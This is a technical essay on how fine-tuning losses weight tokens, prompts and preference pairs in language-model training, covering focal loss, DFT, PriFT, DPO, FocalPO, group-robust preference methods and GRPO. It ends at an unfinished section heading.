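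*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) designed the loss for training models to find objects in photographs. The type of detector it studies examines up to about 100,000 locations per image, nearly all of them background. Suppose 1,000 background locations each have a target probability of 0.99 and one object has 0.1. Under log loss, the background adds 10.1 to the total and the object adds 2.3. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the background adds 0.001 and the object adds 1.9. The aim was to keep many easy examples from outweighing a few hard ones, which is an instrumental reason for priority. The paper also notes that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to outliers.

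Steeper weights distort the model's probabilities. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove that a classifier minimising focal loss still ranks the right option first, but is underconfident whenever its top score is above 0.5. Suppose the right token is A 90 per cent of the time and B otherwise. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.9, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.69. A language model that samples from the focal-loss probabilities would therefore choose B about 31 per cent of the time instead of 10. The paper's formula for recovering the true probabilities assumes that training has found the minimum.

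Focal loss's tendency toward underconfidence can help when a network would otherwise be overconfident. In one of Mukhoti and colleagues' image classifiers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 17.5 to 5.1 percentage points when they replaced log loss with focal loss at γ = 3. In a sentiment classifier, however, this gap rose from 7.4 to 16.1 points. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) tries to correct the underconfidence by also widening the gap between the right class and a competing one.

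### Weighting tokens and weighting prompts

A developer can apply g to the probability of each token or to the probability of the whole response. With log loss the choice makes no difference, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. With any g outside the logarithmic family, the two differ, often greatly. Suppose one response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, and another has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8. Weighting each token by its probability gives weights of 0.9 and 0.8, but weighting each response by its probability gives the first about 130,000 times the weight of the second.

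A model may solve a problem nine times in ten in its own words and still assign a very low probability to the reference solution, so neither that probability nor the probabilities of individual tokens show how well the model handles the prompt. Token-level focal loss gives extra weight to tokens with low probability, including those in responses to easy prompts. To favour badly handled prompts, a developer has to measure the model's pass rate on each prompt and multiply the loss of the whole response by a single weight based on that rate.

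Code for SFT often weights prompts by accident, through how it handles length. Suppose a batch holds a 10-token response and a 1,000-token response. If the code adds up the token losses, as in the objective given in *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the long response supplies 99 per cent of the terms. If the code first averages over each response, both prompts have equal weight, but a token in the short response counts a hundred times as much as one in the long response.

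Length averaging can reverse the priority given to hard tokens. An easy token with probability 0.9 in a 10-token response has a weight of 1.1/10, or 0.11, while a hard token with probability 0.1 in a 1,000-token response has a weight of 10/1,000, or 0.01. Where hard problems need long worked solutions, length averaging takes weight away from the tokens the model predicts worst.

A third convention divides the summed loss by the number of tokens in the batch. All tokens then count equally, but a response's weight depends on the rest of the batch. Each token of a 10-token response has a weight of 1/1,010 when batched with a 1,000-token response, and 1/20 when batched with another 10-token response. A developer should choose the length convention before adding priority weights, because the convention can change a prompt's influence more than any plausible choice of ε.

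### Dynamic fine-tuning

Recent evidence suggests that log loss is often too steep for language models. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach this view in *On the Generalization of SFT* by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. In their version, the model samples a response and earns a reward only if it matches the reference exactly. To reproduce the SFT gradient, the reward must be 1 divided by the probability of the response. Updates are therefore larger when the reference is less likely, and they argue that this makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit.

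Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) cancels the 1/π by multiplying each token's log loss by π. All three prompts in the running example then have a weight of 1, so DFT is an average objective on the scale of target probability. The code must treat the multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the slope would be log π + 1, which is negative when π is below 0.37, and training would make unlikely targets less likely.

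Wu and colleagues describe DFT as the inverse of focal loss, suited to a time when overfitting is a bigger problem than underfitting. They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9 per cent before training, 18.0 after training with log loss and 31.6 after training with DFT. Log loss sometimes reduced accuracy. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the same model fell from 15.9 to 12.6 per cent with log loss but rose to 27.1 with DFT. Weighting by the probability of the whole response gave an average of 15.8, so the benefit depended on weighting each token separately.

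On factual questions, however, log loss did better than DFT. It raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. The model assigns a low probability to a fact it does not know, and it can hardly learn that fact without the factor of 1/π, which DFT removes. Wu and colleagues warn that DFT may also be a poor choice for hard examples and for subjects with little training data.

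### How well the model already knows the task

Li, Qiu and colleagues tested where each loss works best, using the family

(1 − π^α)/α,

whose weights are π^(α − 1). This is Atkinson's power family with ε = 1 − α. Log loss is the limit as α approaches 0, α = 1 has the same gradient as DFT, and any α above 1 gives more weight to likely targets than to unlikely ones.

The tasks were mathematics, medicine and a puzzle in which the model must read words drawn with text characters. The familiarity of each task was measured by the mean target probability before training. The results below are average benchmark accuracy for mathematics and medicine, and the share of exact matches for the puzzle, all in per cent.

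| Task | Starting model | Mean target probability | Log loss | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Puzzle | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Puzzle | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Flat weights clearly outperformed log loss in mathematics, log loss did better on the puzzle, and neither had a consistent advantage in medicine. Across the family, accuracy in mathematics peaked near α = 1 and stayed about the same up to α = 10. On the puzzle, the best setting was α = 0.1, the lowest value in that comparison.

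Part of the contrast may come from how the models were tested. The mathematics scores average 16 responses sampled from the model's full distribution, while in the medical and puzzle tests the model always chose its most likely token. Flat weights concentrate probability on the most likely token. In the earlier example with A and B, the loss at α = 1 is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 1. A model with more concentrated probabilities makes fewer random errors when its responses are sampled, even if it reasons no better.

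A comparison on general instructions avoids this problem because it used the same test for every model. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with each loss and had a judge compare their answers. The models trained with flat weights won 42 per cent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49 per cent at 7 billion and 57 per cent at 14 billion. The learning rate also varied with size, but it was the same for both losses at each size.

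The most important result for a prioritarian concerns seven languages with little training data, including Yoruba, Nepali and Swahili. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 7.1 per cent on general-knowledge questions in these languages before training, 11.5 after training with flat weights and 16.1 with log loss. Log loss was better in every language, and a second model showed the same pattern. A developer who flattens the weights across a mixed dataset because mathematics scores improve may therefore reduce the gains for the users whom the model already serves worst.

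### Why unlikely targets can do harm

Li, Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the harm from ordinary log loss in mathematics to the least likely 10 per cent of tokens. When they kept log loss but ignored every token with a target probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 32.0 per cent, nearly as much as with flat weights.

Many of these tokens seem to reflect style. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after training were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. A reference solution may begin with "Let" where the model would have written "Suppose". Both are fine, but log loss puts a large weight on making the model write "Let".

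Errors in the data can also change which weighting works better. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice science questions, of which it already answered 82 per cent correctly. With clean labels, accuracy rose to 95.0 per cent under log loss and 93.4 under flat weights. After they corrupted some of the labels, accuracy was 27.0 per cent under log loss and 91.6 under flat weights. A fall almost to the level of guessing is surprising for what they call small perturbations, so the effect may be much smaller on other datasets.

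This experiment also suggests that a strong model does not always need flatter weights. The model was equally strong in both cases, yet log loss performed better when the labels were clean. A high mean target probability seems to matter because the remaining unlikely targets are then more likely to reflect noise or style. If a developer has good reason to trust those targets, a strong model can still learn from them with log loss.

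*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite, that easy tokens account for most of the gradient and outweigh the rare tokens on which correct reasoning depends. A single easy token can't do this under log loss, since its push is only 1 − π, but many together can. A hundred tokens at 0.99 have a total push of 1.0, slightly more than the 0.9 from one token at 0.1. The argument is plausible for tokens that carry the reasoning, but π alone can't distinguish a decisive step from an unusual choice of words.

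### Adding a worst-group term over tokens

*SFT-GO* tries to separate them by sorting the tokens in each response into important and unimportant ones before it looks at their losses. Kim, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *SFT-GO*, then minimise

(1 − λ) × average loss + λ × loss of the worse group.

This method applies the worst-group idea from group DRO to groups of tokens within responses, rather than to groups of prompts or users. With λ = 0.9 and 30 per cent of tokens marked important, an important token counts 31 times as much as an unimportant one whenever the important group has the higher loss.

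Kim and colleagues tried three ways of choosing important tokens. One picks words that are frequent in a text but rare in the whole dataset. Another uses LLMLingua-2, a model that shortens prompts by dropping dispensable words. The third picks tokens with high excess loss, meaning the model does much worse on them than a reference model.

The gains were consistent but small. With LLMLingua-2, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 45.1 to 47.3 after training on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and from 50.0 to 51.2 on a larger synthetic dataset. Most of the improvement was on tests of common sense and truthfulness, with almost none on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

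It is unclear whether extra weight on important tokens explains the gains. With the word-frequency method, the loss on important tokens soon fell below the loss on unimportant ones, so the worst-group term switched to the unimportant tokens. Kim and colleagues say that training then resembled ordinary SFT. The word-frequency method still averaged nearly as much as LLMLingua-2 in the first of those comparisons, 47.0 against 47.3.

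### Taking the weights from the pretrained model

In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) trace a further weakness of DFT to its use of weights from the model being trained. Tokens that start out likely get large weights, become more likely and keep their influence, while tokens that start out unlikely get small weights and may become even less likely. When the researchers sorted tokens into five groups by initial probability, DFT raised the probabilities in the top groups to nearly 1 and pushed those in the bottom groups towards 0.

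PriFT computes the weights once, from a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning. The simplest version, PriFT-prob, multiplies each token's log loss by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. If a token's probability starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 during training, the size of the gradient on its logit is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, under DFT, but 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, under PriFT-prob. Like log loss, PriFT-prob thus gives priority to tokens whose probability falls, but it scales that priority by their probability at the start.

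Another version, PriFT-mass, keeps a target token if it and all tokens no more likely than it together have at least half of the probability, and drops it otherwise. For example, it keeps a target with probability 0.3 if that is the model's most likely token, but drops it if another token has probability 0.7. This retains reasonable targets where many continuations are possible.

The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

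| Training | Average pass rate | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 64.1 |
| Log loss | 23.5 | 55.5 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 53.9 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7 | 68.6 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7 | 69.6 |

DFT raised the average pass rate by 15 points but lowered pass@16, the share of problems the model solves at least once in sixteen attempts. Pass@16 depends mostly on problems with low pass rates, so the drop suggests that the model stopped solving some of the hardest ones. Log loss also lowered pass@16 although it favours unlikely tokens, which is further evidence that giving priority to those tokens does not amount to giving priority to the prompts the model handles worst. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, PriFT did better than log loss and DFT on both measures, but no method matched the model's pass@16 of 66.4 before fine-tuning.

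The loss of variety also matters for later training. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B-Base had an average pass rate of 39.6 per cent when first fine-tuned with DFT, 42.7 with log loss and 47.7 with PriFT-mass. Average accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing an SFT loss when RLVR will follow.

PriFT adds about 17 per cent to the computation for two passes of training, since the frozen model needs to process the training set only once. But because the weights are fixed, a new fact to which the frozen model assigned a very low probability keeps a very low weight throughout training. Wang and colleagues leave tasks with weak support from pretraining for future work.

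### When to steepen, keep or flatten the weights

A developer should first compute the starting model's mean target probability separately for each kind of prompt, because a single average can hide a language or subject where that probability is very low. The values of 0.8, 0.5 and near zero in the experiments above are rough guides rather than thresholds.

The developer should flatten the token weights if the mean is around 0.8 and the responses are long and can be worded in many acceptable ways. PriFT is a better first choice than DFT, and the developer should compare the fine-tuned model's pass@16 with the starting model's before accepting a higher average.

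Log loss is worth keeping if the mean is near zero, the model has to learn new facts, or the answers are short and reliable. It is also worth keeping when the mean is around 0.5, because changing the loss brought no consistent gain there and better data is more likely to help.

Token weights steeper than those of log loss are appropriate only if a low target probability almost always means a real mistake, easy examples vastly outnumber hard ones, and the model's probabilities do not have to be accurate. The case for focal loss comes from classifiers, and none of the language-model experiments above shows it beating log loss in SFT.

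A developer can help the prompts that the model handles worst by multiplying the loss of each whole response by a weight based on the prompt's measured pass rate. This weight is chosen separately from the token weights and can work in the opposite direction. In a mathematics dataset, for example, a developer could flatten the token weights within each response and still double the weight of problems that the model rarely solves. With one-token answers, the two kinds of weight multiply. Log loss already applies a weight of 1/p, so multiplying by another 1/p would raise ε from 1 to 2 and the ratio between the weights of the prompts at 0.1 and 0.9 from 9 to 81.

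## Weighting in preference training

Preference data don't show how well a model handles a prompt. A judge who picks one of two responses indicates which is better, but both could be excellent or both useless. A developer who wants to give extra weight to the prompts the model handles worst therefore needs a separate measure of performance on each prompt. Reward models produce scores, but these aren't comparable across prompts.

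### Why reward scores don't compare across prompts

A reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a number, r(x, y). Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers response A to response B with probability

σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means 73 per cent, and a difference of 2.2 means 90 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the judges' actual choices are as probable as possible.

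The formula uses only differences between responses to the same prompt. A developer could add any constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next, without changing the fit to the data. Suppose the model's response scores 1 on a question about an eviction notice and 6 on a request for a limerick. Adding 10 to every score on the eviction question would make the limerick the lower-scoring prompt, and the developer could not tell from any amount of preference data which version is right.

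A prioritarian objective weights each prompt according to the level of its score, so the developer has to choose a zero point for each prompt to define which prompts are worse off. An average objective doesn't require this choice, because moving the zero points changes the total by the same amount whatever the model does.

Different zero points can lead to opposite answers. The table compares the model's current response with two zero points, a reference response (such as one written by an expert) and the model's average response before training.

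| | Eviction notice | Limerick |
|---|---|---|
| Present response | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Reference response | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Average response before training | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Score relative to the reference | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Score relative to the model before training | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The eviction question is worse off than the limerick when both are compared with the reference, and exponential weights at τ = 1 give it 2.7 times the limerick's weight. When both are compared with the model before training, the limerick is worse off and gets 4.5 times the weight of the eviction question. Comparing with the reference shows how far the model still falls short, while comparing with the earlier model shows progress since training began. Someone who wants to help the prompts the model handles worst should care about the shortfall.

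The differences measure how consistently judges choose, not how much the choice matters, so even with a zero point, equal differences need not be equal benefits. If judges prefer one limerick to another nine times in ten, and one answer about a drug dose to another just as often, both differences are 2.2.

### Anchors a developer can use

An anchor gives scores on different prompts a common meaning. Three are practical when there is no answer key.

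| Anchor | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference response | Reward for the model's response minus reward for the reference | A poor reference makes a badly handled prompt look well handled |
| Rubric | Share of written requirements that the response meets | The requirements may be easier to meet on some prompts |
| Win rate | Share of comparisons won against a fixed opponent model | Two equally bad responses give a win rate of 0.5 |

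I would start with a rubric if experts can write one because, unlike win rates and reward differences, it can show that both the model and its rival failed. Either family of g works for rubric scores and win rates. Reward differences can be negative, so only the exponential family works for them unless the developer converts them into predicted win rates against the reference. Those predicted win rates are 0.12 for the eviction question and 0.27 for the limerick.

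The anchor has to stay fixed during training. If the anchor is always the latest version of the model, the expected win rate is 0.5 on every prompt, so every prompt gets the same weight, however badly the model handles it.

### The weight built into DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) already weights its preference pairs unequally, which can be derived in five steps. Here π(y) is the probability the model assigns to the whole response y, and π₀(y) is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model made before preference training.

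1. Training with a reward model maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty β limits how far the model can move.
2. For each prompt, the best solution is π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.
3. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z(x).
4. Subtracting the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's cancels β log Z(x). What remains is the margin m, which depends only on the two models' probabilities. DPO minimises −log a, where a = σ(m) is the probability that the model's implied rewards give to the judge's choice.
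5. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − a). Each pair therefore pushes its own margin up with a weight of 1 − a.

A pair that the model ranks wrongly, with a = 0.1, has a weight of 0.9, while a pair with a = 0.9 has a weight of 0.1. On the scale of a, this weighting corresponds to the logarithmic g, with the same nine-to-one ratio as log loss on pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9.

This weighting prioritizes pairs, and a pair's weight can have little to do with how well the model handles the prompt. When training begins, π equals π₀, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether the model answers the prompt superbly or always gets it wrong. The weights then change as the model moves away from its starting point. DPO's implied rewards also leave out the term β log Z(x), which differs between prompts, so they have the same missing constant as a reward model.

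Disagreement between judges also produces large weights. Suppose 60 judges prefer A to B and 40 prefer B. The loss is lowest when the model gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning. The 40 pairs that favour B then have a weight of 0.6 each and the 60 that favour A have a weight of 0.4 each, so the total weight on each side is 24 and the opposing updates balance. The larger weight on the minority's pairs keeps the model's estimate accurate, but it doesn't mean the model is handling the prompt badly.

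### What FocalPO changes

Some evidence suggests that DPO's weights are too steep. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model ranks wrongly, even though it gives them the most weight. It multiplies the loss by a^γ, with γ = 0.05. This factor grows with a, which is the reverse of focal loss, despite the name.

Liu and colleagues say that the method prioritises pairs the model already ranks correctly. Their formula has a milder effect. Differentiating the loss gives a weight of

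(1 − a) × a^γ × (1 + γ log a).

The table compares this with DPO and with ordinary focal loss at γ = 1, which they also tested.

| Probability of the judge's choice, a | DPO | FocalPO | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

FocalPO still gives a pair at a = 0.1 about seven times the weight of one at a = 0.9, compared with nine times under DPO and more than fifty under focal loss. As the model's ranking of a pair gets worse, the weight rises until a is near 0.1, where the model already ranks the pair wrongly, and then falls. The mismatch with the description may come from a late change. Liu and colleagues first considered the factor (1 − a)^(−γ), which would raise the weight of well-ranked pairs, but it often made the gradients numerically invalid.

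They trained two models and had GPT-4 models compare the responses with reference answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions, Llama-3-Instruct-8B won 48.2 per cent of comparisons after DPO and 54.7 per cent after FocalPO when the results were corrected for response length. Without the correction, the figures were 47.5 and 49.8 per cent. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the figures were 33.1 and 34.6 per cent. For the second model, Mistral-7B, FocalPO beat DPO by 0.7 to 1.9 points on the same measures. Ordinary focal loss did worse than DPO.

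These results are a reason not to make DPO's weighting steeper by default, but they are weak evidence for making it flatter. Most of the gains are small for benchmarks of this size, and the test of steeper weights used a single, much larger change, with γ at 1 instead of 0.05. Average win rates also don't show what happened to the prompts the models handled worst. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model scored 75.7 per cent before preference training, 75.4 after DPO and 72.6 after FocalPO.

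### When the badly served are people

Judges often disagree because they want different things. A prompt then has no single score, and the developer has to compare how well the model serves different people.

Sometimes the model can satisfy nearly everyone. In Bakker and colleagues' 2022 experiment on finding agreement, even the utilitarian rule, which ranks candidate statements by mean agreement, raised the least satisfied person's agreement.

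The choice of rule matters more when preferences conflict. Suppose 80 per cent of judges like short answers and 20 per cent like long ones. A single reward model learns that short answers usually win, and a language model trained on it will tend to give everyone short answers. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove an impossibility result about aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward model. They instead fit several reward models with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each person's choices and refitting the reward models to those estimates, so it doesn't need group labels. The language model then learns to maximise the lowest of the groups' expected rewards. They tested the method on GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu2, both now old models.

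The missing constant is a problem here too, because the method compares reward levels between groups. Suppose the first group's reward model scores short answers at 2 and long ones at 0, and the second group's does the reverse. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best compromise is to give long answers half the time, so that each group's average is 1. Adding 1 to all the second group's scores fits that group's choices equally well, but it changes the best compromise to giving long answers a quarter of the time. A developer using this method should first shift each group's scores so that a common anchor scores zero. The anchor could be a reference response that each group rates equally good by its own standards.

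In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply group DRO to DPO, so a group's weight grows with its accumulated loss. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards doesn't affect these weights, because the loss depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. They add the group's name to the prompt so that the model can answer each group differently. They also multiply each pair's loss by N/Nₖ, where N is the total number of pairs and Nₖ is the number from that group. If a group supplies 100 of 1,000 pairs, training draws its pairs a tenth of the time, and the factor of 10 compensates for this.

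If the prompt names the group, a sufficiently flexible model could give every group its ideal response. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, in this case, maximising the worst group's reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, has the same solution as maximising the average. Group weights can still matter in practice because the groups share the model's parameters.

The method was tested on Gemma-2B with survey questions from five countries, ranging from 309 questions for China to 712 for Japan. The preferred response was a country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. Training used identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with the squared distance between a pair's margin and a fixed target. Over five runs, weighting by country lowered the highest country loss, raised the lowest country accuracy and narrowed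 the gap between countries. The two countries that gained weight were the ones the model handled worst before preference training.

In simulations with two groups, the method also did better than weights based on group size alone, because those weights don't account for one group's preferences being harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant advantage when the groups were equal in size and similar in difficulty. They warn that a worst-group objective often lowers average performance or the best group's results, and they offer a version that balances the worst group's performance against the average.

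A high loss is an imperfect sign that a group is badly served, because disagreement within the group also raises it. If the members of one group split evenly on every pair, its DPO loss can't fall below 0.69, however good the model is. If another group splits nine to one, its loss can fall to 0.33. The first group could keep getting extra weight long after the model had learned all it could from that group's choices. The survey experiment avoided this by treating each country's most popular answer as its only preference, so people with minority views within a country got no protection. A developer can reduce the problem by using excess loss, which is the group's loss minus the loss that a model trained only on that group's data reaches on new examples.

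*MPO* (2025) argues that balancing competing objectives makes MaxMin-RLHF unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. It proposes mixing preferences in a post-processing step instead. This may save computation, but a developer who wants to favour the worst-off group still has to make the groups' scores comparable.

### Risk-sensitive preference games

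Using win rates from the start also avoids the problem of the missing constant. In Nash learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce responses that a judge prefers to those of an opponent, usually a copy of itself. The method needs only the probability of winning each comparison, which always lies between 0 and 1.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, replace the average win rate with a measure that emphasises the worst comparisons. Suppose the opponent produces eight responses to a prompt. Response A has a 0.6 chance of beating each one, while response B has a 0.8 chance against six and a 0.1 chance against the other two. B has the higher average, 0.625 against 0.6. CVaR at 0.25 averages only the worst quarter of the comparisons, so it scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.1. Horwitz and colleagues also tested exponential weights.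 They prove that, for a broad class of such measures, a model can still train against a copy of itself instead of a separate opponent model.

The trained objective gives priority to bad comparisons within a prompt. In an appendix, Horwitz and colleagues describe an alternative that gives priority to badly handled prompts instead. This alternative leaves the ideal solution for each prompt unchanged and affects only which prompts the training concentrates on.

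Their experiments used a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 and a dataset in which judges had labelled responses for both helpfulness and harm. A response won if one model preferred it and another rated it safer. The main evaluation used 100 prompts from each of four categories: random prompts, prompts where the helpfulness and safety labels conflict, prompts with severe safety problems, and prompts with mild ones. The table gives the percentage-point change in average win rate on the worst quarter of prompts in each category, compared with training on the ordinary average. It shows the paper's risk settings converted to the temperature τ used above. "Two-step" means each update first looks ahead to the opponent's next move.

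| Training objective | Random | Conflict | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, τ = 0.2 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Exponential, τ = 0.1 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 |
| Exponential, τ = 0.2, two-step | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 |
| CVaR at 0.25 | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| CVaR at 0.125 | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

Horwitz and colleagues say the gains were largest where the safety and preference labels conflict, but their figures show this in only one row out of five. In the other four, including both CVaR rows, the largest gain was on random prompts.

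Part of the gain probably came from extra samples. The baseline compared each response with one response from the opponent, while the risk-sensitive runs appear to have used eight. When the baseline also used eight, the win rates on random prompts were "largely indistinguishable", according to the paper. The risk-sensitive models still did better on the conflict prompts, most clearly on the severe ones. This fairer comparison supports a modest benefit on difficult prompts, but the worst quarter of 100 prompts is only 25, and the reported uncertainties on the worst eighth of random prompts were around 10 points.

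The experiments also tested fixed prompt weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which increased with the severity of the harm. The model trained with these weights did better than the ordinary average on the severe and mild categories, but was a few points behind the best risk-sensitive models overall. This doesn't show whether giving extra weight to badly handled prompts would work, because severity labels don't measure how well the model responds.

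### Adding a weight for the prompt

A developer can make DPO favour badly handled prompts by sampling the current model's responses, scoring them against a fixed anchor, and multiplying the loss of every pair for a prompt by a weight that is larger when the prompt's average score is lower. The scores should come from new responses because the stored pairs often come from other models and are weak evidence of how the current model performs.

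The loss needs to be corrected for the number of pairs per prompt before any priority weights are added. If judges rank four responses to one prompt and the dataset includes every pair, that prompt contributes six pairs, while a prompt with two responses contributes one. Dividing each pair's loss by the number of pairs for its prompt removes this accidental weighting.

DPO's own weights can still outweigh the prompt weights. If two prompts have win rates of 0.1 and 0.9 against a fixed opponent, and g is the square root, the first prompt gets three times the weight of the second. But if the model already ranks the first prompt's pair correctly (a = 0.9) and the second's wrongly (a = 0.1), DPO gives the second pair nine times the weight of the first. The combined weight is then three times larger for the second prompt, which the model already handles well. Training in rounds reduces this problem.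 If the developer collects new pairs for each round and uses the current model as the new reference, every pair starts again at a = 0.5, and the prompt weights alone determine the initial priority.

Extra weight helps only if the chosen response is better than what the model already produces. When both responses to a hard question are wrong, a larger weight pushes the model harder towards the less objectionable one. The developer should check the chosen responses against the same anchor and replace the poor ones before raising their weight.

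## Finding the weights that reinforcement learning already applies

Unlike preference training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a score that means the same thing on every prompt, the pass rate p. Before adding priority weights, a developer should find out which weights the training algorithm already applies. Davis and Recht show that when every response is either right or wrong, several popular algorithms raise the average of h(p) over the prompts, where h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. The slope of h at a prompt's pass rate is the priority weight the algorithm already gives that prompt.

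### From advantages to h(p)

These algorithms give each sampled response an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability. In the derivation below, π(y) is the model's probability of giving response y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters.

1. The update is the average, over the sampled responses, of the advantage times ∇ log π(y).
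2. The gradient ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y). Sampling draws each response with probability π(y), which cancels the denominator in the expected update. If right responses had an advantage of 1 and wrong ones 0, the expected update would be the sum of ∇π(y) over all right responses. This sum is ∇p, because p is the total probability of the right responses.
3. The probabilities of right and wrong responses add up to 1, so the same sum over the wrong responses is −∇p. If right responses have advantage b and wrong ones have advantage a, the expected update is (b − a)∇p.
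4. The gap b − a can depend on p. Let h be the function whose slope, h′(p), equals this gap. By the chain rule, h′(p)∇p = ∇h(p), so the update climbs h(p), and training on many prompts climbs the average of h(p).

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) independently reached the same result in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. A developer can use this result to find the weights from the code, because the weight at any pass rate is the advantage of a correct response minus the advantage of an incorrect one.

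As shown earlier, applying a concave function to right-or-wrong rewards can't favour hard prompts. Weighting through advantages can, because the algorithm computes each advantage from the whole group's results, which lets it vary with the pass rate.

The simple formulas below assume large groups and newly sampled responses for every update. They leave out the KL penalty and clipping, two common additions to GRPO. Clipping limits how far a single update can change a response's probability.

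### The weights on the running example

REINFORCE (1992) uses the reward as the advantage. The gap between the advantages of right and wrong responses is 1 at every pass rate, so h(p) = p and the objective is the plain average of the pass rates. The prompts at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all have a weight of 1. Many newer versions subtract the group's mean reward, which gives right responses an advantage of 1 − p and wrong ones −p. This makes the updates less noisy, and the objective stays the same because the gap is still 1.

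Rejection sampling discards the wrong responses and averages ∇ log π(y) over the right ones. Each right response counts more when there are fewer of them, so its advantage is 1/p. This is the slope of log p, the prioritarian objective with ε = 1. The three weights are therefore 10, 2 and 1.1.

GRPO divides the mean-centred rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for right-or-wrong rewards, where p is the success rate. This changes the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of 2 arcsin √p. The weights are 3.3, 2 and 3.3 at success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

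### Why GRPO is not prioritarian

GRPO's weight on a prompt falls as the pass rate increases to 0.5, then rises. Below 0.5, its h is concave and gives hard prompts mild priority, much like a power function with ε = 0.5. Above 0.5, h is convex, which violates the Pigou-Dalton axiom. Suppose an update changes two prompts' pass rates from 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.9. The worse prompt loses as much as the better one gains, yet the sum of 2 arcsin √p rises from 4.20 to 4.27.

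In the running example, GRPO's objective favours the easy prompt even more than the plain average does. Raising the third prompt from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 0.36 to the GRPO sum, while raising the first from 0.10 to 0.15 adds 0.15. The easy prompt's gain is therefore worth 2.4 times as much as the hard prompt's, compared with 1.6 times under the plain average. With a logarithmic g, the hard prompt's gain is worth more.

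Whether GRPO gives priority to the worst prompts depends on the dataset. It does if all the pass rates are below 0.5. But if many prompts are nearly solved, those prompts can have the largest weights. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.95 has a weight of 4.6, compared with 3.3 for a prompt at 0.1.

### What removing the standard deviation changes

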